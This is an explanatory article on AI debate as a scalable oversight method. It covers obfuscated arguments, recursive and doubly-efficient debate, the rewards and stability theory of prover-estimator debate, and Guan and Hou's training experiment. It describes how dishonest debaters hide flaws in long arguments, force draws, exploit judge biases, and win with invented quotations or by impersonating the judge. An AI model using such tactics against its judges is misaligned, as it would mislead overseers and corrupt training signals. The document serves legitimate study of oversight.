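Under the rule that scores probabilities, the honest debater can lose far more from a judge's mistake than it gains from a correct decision, even though its probabilities are closer to the truth. Suppose each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's decision. On a step of the sound argument, the honest debater gives a 99.99% probability that the step is correct, and the dishonest one gives 99%. If the judge finds the step correct, the honest debater is ahead by ln(0.9999/0.99), or about 0.01 points. If the judge mistakenly finds it wrong, the honest debater is behind by ln(0.01/0.0001), or about 4.6 points.

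If the judge wrongly rejects more than about one correct step in 460, the honest debater would therefore score lower than its opponent on average. The honest debater could avoid this by also saying 99%, but then the two would tie.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty when they wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions. One argument already had about 30 claims when it was less than half written. The largest disagreement over any of its final claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

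#### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Some long arguments are safer because one mistake would not overturn them. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion can be false only if at least 20 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking ten steps at random will find an error at least 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument that is either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

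### Why the earlier defences miss it

Verbosity bias is a fault in the judge, but an obfuscated argument can fool a judge without that bias. In the 100-step example, the judge correctly rules that the step it examines is true, so the dishonest debater wins.

An overload of claims is closer to an obfuscated argument, but the honest debater knows which claims are false and runs out of room to refute them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related tactic, in which a dishonest debater makes plausible claims that take a long time to disprove, until the judge runs out of patience. More time or space would help against both tactics, but it helps against an obfuscated argument only if there is enough to go through most of the steps.

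Word limits do not shorten the argument behind the transcript. Barnes and colleagues already had a 250-character limit. Each round added at most about 1,000 characters of claims and objections, but the underlying argument could double in size. Ten rounds take up to 10,000 characters and can represent 1,024 final claims, while twenty rounds take up to 20,000 characters and can represent more than a million. The judge reads only the path that the debate followed, and every turn on it may be short and clear.

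Quote matching can confirm that a debater copied a passage correctly, but the error may be in what the debater infers from it. Even if the false step were a quotation, the software would have to check that particular quotation to catch it. If a program can check every step with little compute, as Lean does for proofs, the debate is unnecessary.

More attentive judges do not help either, because a correct step contains no error to find. The researchers' judges had already passed the screening test. Cross-examination helps with vague claims, but the claims about RSA-2048 are precise.

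The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate, which relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, we can trust essentially only the conclusions it could verify with its own resources. The debaters could then simply write out the full argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

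According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws were as worrying as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw gives no useful training signal.

### Proposed answers

#### Recognising a suspicious argument

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was deceptive in this way. This might work for RSA-2048, where the judge can see that the dishonest argument depends on a search nobody has carried out.

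Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An experienced physicist may sense that a problem will be simpler to solve with energy than with forces, because many earlier problems were, but would find it hard to prove this to a judge who has not solved those problems. Barnes told Filan that a strange argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy", but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

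A rule against long arguments that depend on every step would also penalize honest debaters. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts that a layperson can't follow, and has to replace them with many small steps to explain it. The honest argument then becomes long too, and a mistake in any step can make it fail. It also no longer matches how the expert reached the answer, so the judge can't dismiss an argument just because the debater didn't originally reason that way.

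#### Writing out the whole argument first

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. The honest debater could look for a contradiction, or pick out an unsupported claim and demand the sentence that supports it.

Barnes replied that this would work, and was close to how developers would probably run debate in practice. But it limits debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. They can easily write out 100 steps, but writing out a million would lose the efficiency that recursive debate was meant to provide.

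#### Giving the opponent more time

Some errors are hard to find only because the opponent has too little time. In a discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate, one of the researchers suggests giving each side extra computing power in turn and checking whether the winner changes. A judge has reason to distrust an answer that survives only while its opponent has few resources.

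This should work when only modest extra effort is needed. In the 100-step case, an opponent that could examine every step closely might find the error. With RSA-2048, doubling the honest debater's computing power still gives it no realistic chance of finding a factor, so the answer does not change.

#### Showing that the speaker doesn't know either

The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor in a given range but has no way of knowing this. The honest debater could point that out, but the accusation alone does not settle much, because the dishonest debater can accuse its opponent of the same thing. The 2024 post turns this accusation into a test.

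The honest debater secretly picks two large primes and multiplies them. It then asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The honest debater knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy wrongly says there is no such factor, the honest debater can produce one and show that its opponent claims knowledge it lacks.

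In this test, a debater who can judge each step should do well on similar questions with known answers, while one who is guessing should not. However, the honest debater must invent questions that it knows the answers to, that look like the original ones, and that are hard for its opponent.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a case where inventing a question with a known answer is infeasible. Cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble data, so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input. If the question must ask for an input that produces one fixed output, inventing it is as hard as solving it. If the output can vary, the honest debater can choose an input first and run the function on it. It is less clear how a debater would invent a suitable physics question, such as one about the pressure in a pipe.

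A commenter raised the simpler objection that the copy could just answer "I don't know." The researchers replied that repeated answers like this would count against the dishonest debater only if the new questions were about as hard as the original ones. They did not know how to define that similarity usefully.

#### Changing the protocol

Researchers have also tried to design the game so that obfuscation is a losing strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) does this by assuming that an argument's conclusion is stable, a condition the next section explains. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an area of active research.

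### Whether models make such arguments

The existing examples were all made deliberately. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They did not report how often these arguments deceived judges. They also did not systematically ask other experts to find the flaws, so another physicist might have found an error that a debater missed. Barnes acknowledged to Filan in 2021 that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct such arguments.

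The training experiments in the earlier sections do not fill the gap. Their debaters won with harsh language, invented quotations and remarks that impersonated the judge. Lyu and colleagues found that training first reinforces tricks a model already produces often. If that holds for debate, these simple tactics would spread long before carefully built arguments with hidden flaws. Obfuscated arguments may therefore become a problem only once developers have made the judge resistant to easier tricks.

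In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to debate about stories using the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to prevent obfuscation. The debaters fell into degenerate strategies instead of learning to argue truthfully, which is a reason to doubt that the protocol's theoretical guarantee carries over to training. But the models had only about a billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about whether a capable model would learn to hide an error.

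A model can produce one of these arguments without intending to deceive. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. If a model makes an honest mistake in a long argument and nobody finds it, the judge may accept the conclusion, and training will then reward the argument. Such rewards could gradually lead the model to favour arguments whose mistakes are hard to find.

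A direct test would use arguments of different lengths, some sound and some with one planted error. Researchers would ask a critic as capable as the proposer whether each conclusion is right and, if not, which step is wrong. If the critic still recognised false conclusions but got worse at locating the error as the arguments grew longer, the test would have found the gap that obfuscation relies on. Repeating it during debate training would show whether the gap widens without anyone telling the proposer to exploit it.

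## Settling a long argument by examining small parts of it

Recursive debate aims to let a judge decide a long argument after reading only a small part of it, so that padding elsewhere has no effect. But if the argument contains an error, the judge has to examine a part that contains it, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows which part that is. Theorists have worked on two ways to address this. In one, the debaters write the argument out in full so that the opponent can check every step. In the other, the opponent states how likely each part is to be wrong, without having to find the error.

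### One path through a large tree

The case for debate in theory comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n. For n = 100, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can decide then depends on how much debate it sees:

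| What the judge sees | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) | P |
| One debater's statement x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". In the third row, the answer is yes if the first debater can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever the second debater replies. P contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve alone, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution. Σ₂P allows one reply, and each further statement moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Irving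 and colleagues showed that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which debate gives the right answer when both debaters play perfectly.

Counting primes is one example of how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and says how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her previous claim, and Bob picks a half where the count is wrong.

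| Disputed range | Alice's claim | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can see is false because 9 is 3 × 3. The judge has done four additions and tested one number instead of sixteen. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had said six, she could have made every split true, and Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

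A calculation that runs in sequence can also be treated as a tree. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds narrow a million steps down to one.

The method's weakness is that Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can easily work this out for 16 numbers, but for counting the primes of up to 100 bits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 10¹⁵ steps (roughly 2^(n/2) for n bits). Their theorem assumes that the debaters can do such calculations, but real models often can't.

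### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Its method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

They also model human judgement explicitly, as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. Complexity theorists already knew how a weak judge could check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover, but that method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement, so it can fail when the computation consults an oracle. Two competing debaters can still make the judge's task manageable in that case.

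In its simplest form, doubly-efficient debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the argument. Where a step needs human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with at most one question to a person.

If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people have to answer stays the same however large T is. If a model writes a long legal contract, for example, a human rater might read only a few sentences of it.

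In this protocol, Bob can find any error in Alice's argument, because he has time to go through all of her steps and, by assumption, can predict what a person would say about each one.

#### How little the judge has to read

Alice's transcript can be very long, but the judge reads almost none of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little is enough. They treat the argument as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this comes to

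$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}$$

The judge reads about 23 bits for a million gates and about 33 for a billion, so doubling the argument adds one bit. The judge cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any debate protocol.

These figures assume all-powerful debaters, and a person judging a step in ordinary language would need more context than a gate's two inputs. Still, the figures show that limits on a debater's writing are unnecessary when the judge looks up one step instead of reading the whole argument.

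#### When people disagree about a step

The 2023 paper also covers questions that people do not always answer the same way. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one as flawed. The model has to predict how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the judge puts the question to several people, and the model wins if close to 75% of them agree.

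Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K². K can be small for a conclusion that rests on an average of many studies. For an argument of 100 steps that must all hold, K is close to 100 and K² is 10,000, so the protocol saves no human effort.

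The number of questions is constant, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step, because it tests the prediction to within a fraction of a percentage point. The researchers' machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but any practical version of the protocol would have to accept a looser match.

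#### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate assumes that the debaters can write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be infeasible even for a problem that a model solves easily. If a model reaches an answer in 10,000 steps, and each step takes 10,000 more to explain to a person, the full explanation has 100 million steps.

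A recursive version would be much shorter, at 20,000 steps in total. The model would write out its own 10,000 steps, the opponent would pick one, and the model would explain only that one. But the opponent may not know which of the 10,000 steps is wrong, so the shortcut makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a recursive protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem and gives these rules:

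1. The prover answers a question yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. It can say, for example, that exactly one is false but that it could be any of them.
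4. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The prover says whether the last probability is too low, too high or about right, and the human judge decides whether that last claim is true.

In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to choose which part of the argument to attack, but here the prover does. The prover gains only by showing that a particular probability is too high or too low. If neither side can find the error, the prover can't identify a probability to challenge.

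#### The rewards

The prover's average reward in a debate with d rounds of splitting is

$$R = \frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{s_k\,(m_k - p_k)}{\rho^{k}} + s_0\,(t - p_0)$$

The estimator receives −R. The first term rewards the prover for agreeing with the estimator at the start. Here, a is the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.

The middle terms reward the prover for catching inconsistencies. Here, k counts down from d to 1, p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and m is the probability implied by its new figures for the subclaims. The value of s is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last term, t is 1 if the judge finds the final claim true and 0 otherwise.

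Each stage counts ρ times as much as the one before, so even if an estimator lies for several rounds, an honest prover gains more than it has lost when the estimator tells the truth again or the judge intervenes.

#### Stability

The number ρ describes how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and for every way the errors could coincide.

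Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are flawed, leaving six or fewer of the twelve. If exactly two are flawed, and they are equally likely to be any of the eight, each of the eight is wrong with probability only 1/4, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. The claim is therefore stable with ρ = 4.

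An argument whose twelve steps must all hold is more fragile. One wrong step makes the conclusion wrong, so the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each step has only a 1/12 probability of being wrong. In this case ρ is 12, and in general ρ for such an argument equals its number of steps.

#### One round with numbers

Take the drug example with a single split and ρ = 4, so the three stages carry weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The prover correctly says that most of the studies find that the drug works. The table shows how much the prover earns from different estimators:

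| What the estimator says | Start | Consistency | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% for the claim, then the truth about each study | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.156 |
| 0% for the claim, then the truth about each study | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% for the claim, and two of the eight favourable studies are flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The estimator loses the least by telling the truth. In the last row, it gives each favourable study a 75% chance of being sound, which leaves the drug without a majority. These lies are consistent with each other, but each is 25 points too low, so the prover can challenge any of the eight estimates as too low. The judge then reads that one study and finds it sound, which earns the prover 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

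### What happens to a hidden error

We can apply the same weights to the 100-step argument with one wrong step, putting all the steps in a single split for simplicity. The prover claims that the conclusion is true. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. It also assigns a 100% probability to exactly one step being wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one, so each step has a 99% chance of being right. The estimator's probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the first two stages.

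The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 in the 99% of cases where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the 1% where it is wrong:

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

The same argument would win 99% of the time in an ordinary recursive debate, but here it earns the prover nothing on average, even though the estimator still cannot locate the error. The prover would have earned 0.0625 against this estimator by admitting at the start that the conclusion was false.

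The difficulty arises when an argument of the same form is sound, because a dishonest estimator can still make the same claims, that the conclusion is false and that one unknown step is wrong. The prover now gains 0.01 whichever step it picks. An honest estimator would have had to give up 0.0625, so the estimator does better by lying, and the prover earns little more for a true conclusion than for a false one.

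This happens because the argument's ρ is 100, while the rules are set for a ρ of 4. Raising that setting to 100 would make lying unprofitable again, but it would shrink the reward for honesty to 1/10,000. Checking all 100 steps would be easier than running enough debates to detect such a small reward.

### What the theorem proves

The first half of the theorem is completeness. If there is a ρ-stable argument for the right answer and an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in it, the prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power the estimator has.

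Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can earn at most 60% of the honest reward, plus a small margin η. The estimator can reduce η by using more computation. This half does not require stability, so obfuscation can increase the prover's reward by at most η. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions and does not ensure the right verdict in any particular debate.

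To achieve this, the estimator needs only probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, then repeatedly finding any test the prover could carry out that reveals a systematic error and adjusting the probabilities to remove it. The number of adjustments is limited, which bounds the computation the estimator needs.

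That overhead includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 512 for three subclaims but about 69 billion for twelve, so the prover would have to split even the twelve studies over several rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect q to be a small constant.

Prover-estimator debate saves work only if ρ is well below q, the number of subclaims per split. In ordinary recursive debate with d rounds, an opponent that picks subclaims at random would need about q^d debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. With ten subclaims per split and five rounds, ordinary debate would need about 100,000 debates, while prover-estimator debate would need about 1,000 if ρ is 4. If every step must hold, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

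The proof also does not provide a way to train the estimator, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which are available only with exponential computing power. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training may not find it.

### The dispute over whether this solves obfuscation

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol for other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and readers discussed it in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the proof but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes also found the paper's title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading.

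Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve Barnes and Christiano's original examples, because they had asked for a way to tell sound long arguments from unsound ones, not just a way to reject false conclusions.

The researcher Jacob Pfau asked why the result should not count as a substantial update. He wrote that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but most people aware of the problem probably had not, so a proof that the honest side can defend itself against obfuscated falsehoods would be important news to them. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and wanted more experiments with people, as well as datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments.

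The paper supports Barnes on the main point. It says that the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are unstable, and that it rejects both to be safe. This is better than a protocol that rewards the false ones, but it still does not let a judge trust a long, unstable argument that is correct.

#### How common stable arguments are

The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where a conclusion often rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Mathematical proofs are an exception, since one wrong step can invalidate them, but software such as Lean could check those.

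In the post, Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. The proof is for the version of the theory that preceded the correction. Using it would also require a judge to recognise whether pieces of evidence are independent, which the post lists as an open problem.

Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find. A model might learn to translate a language from a large body of text without seeing a translation. It could then translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short, stable argument for the translation. But Barnes acknowledged that such cases might be rare, and that the people in the 2019 physics debates might have used the wrong tactics. Perhaps they could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

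Barnes also objected that the definition of stability was too strict because it ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ in each round. This only partly answers the objection, because an argument that needs every step still gets no benefit.

Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist. Pfau suggested a test in which debaters see a textbook proof and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. The debaters would have to rely on their sense of which proof is natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence that a proof is natural.

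#### A stronger prover or a biased judge

One commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator could not defend against.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as believing claims that sound positive. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one reaches the judge, so it could exploit that bias. An estimator that predicted the judge's mistakes might then contradict its own earlier estimates, while one that ignored them would lose the final stage. Irving called this a big issue and hoped for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error. A bias towards length would have less effect here than in an ordinary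 debate, because the judge decides only one claim, but a bias towards a certain tone or subject could still matter.

### Checking a stable argument without an opponent

If an argument is stable, a judge may be able to check it with only one debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models and a reason for one of them to be truthful, and that developers may have neither. They designed protocols in which a single untrusted prover convinces the judge.

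Their main protocols require an argument that still holds if a small share of the human judgements are mistaken, so that random checks are likely to expose a false conclusion. The protocols also make the prover commit to its answers in advance and prove that it asked the right questions, so that it can't change its answers later or swap in different questions.

This method cannot always replace debate. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. Fragile computations are again the obstacle, because the judge would have to check every answer. The prover must also carry out the whole computation, as in doubly-efficient debate. Prover-estimator debate has the advantage when an argument is stable but too long for anyone to write out.

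### Training language models in the protocol

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate, using the version of the theory from before the correction. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset Khan and colleagues used. The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

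The estimator trained after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, following the theory's recommendation to let the estimator adapt to each version of the prover. The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's label. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The prover received rewards for exposing wrong probabilities and for splits that led to correct answers.

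Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows basic problems. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though its input included the passage.

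Guan and Hou say in their abstract that the agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative behaviour. Their measurements fit the second description better, because the prover hardly changed and so cannot have learned much about exploiting its opponent.

#### Whether the theory or the training failed

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game can reward honesty when both players play well but give poor players no useful signal for improving. In their runs, each problem made the others worse. Incoherent splits made the judge's labels noisy, noisy labels kept the estimator from learning, and an unreliable estimator gave the prover little to learn from.

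They rightly do not regard the result as a refutation of the theory. The theorem's guarantee for honest provers applies only if the prover can answer every subclaim and splits claims in a stable way, and these provers could not split claims coherently. Its guarantee against dishonest provers assumes an estimator that plays close to its best response. The experiment also trained the estimator on its own accuracy, whereas in the theory the estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward.

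The failure is stronger evidence about the training, but even there it is limited. Guan and Hou call the mismatch structural and not due to a lack of scale, yet they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Separating these explanations would require runs with much more capable models. The experiment does expose a gap in the theory, which assumes that a good way to split the claim exists but does not explain how a model would learn to find it.

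It also leaves the protocol's defence against obfuscation untested, because the researchers did not plant hidden errors or measure whether provers created them. To build up to that test, they propose first making sure that the judge's labels are consistent, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims before it faces a prover that is also learning. They would try deep arguments with hidden flaws only once both models train stably.
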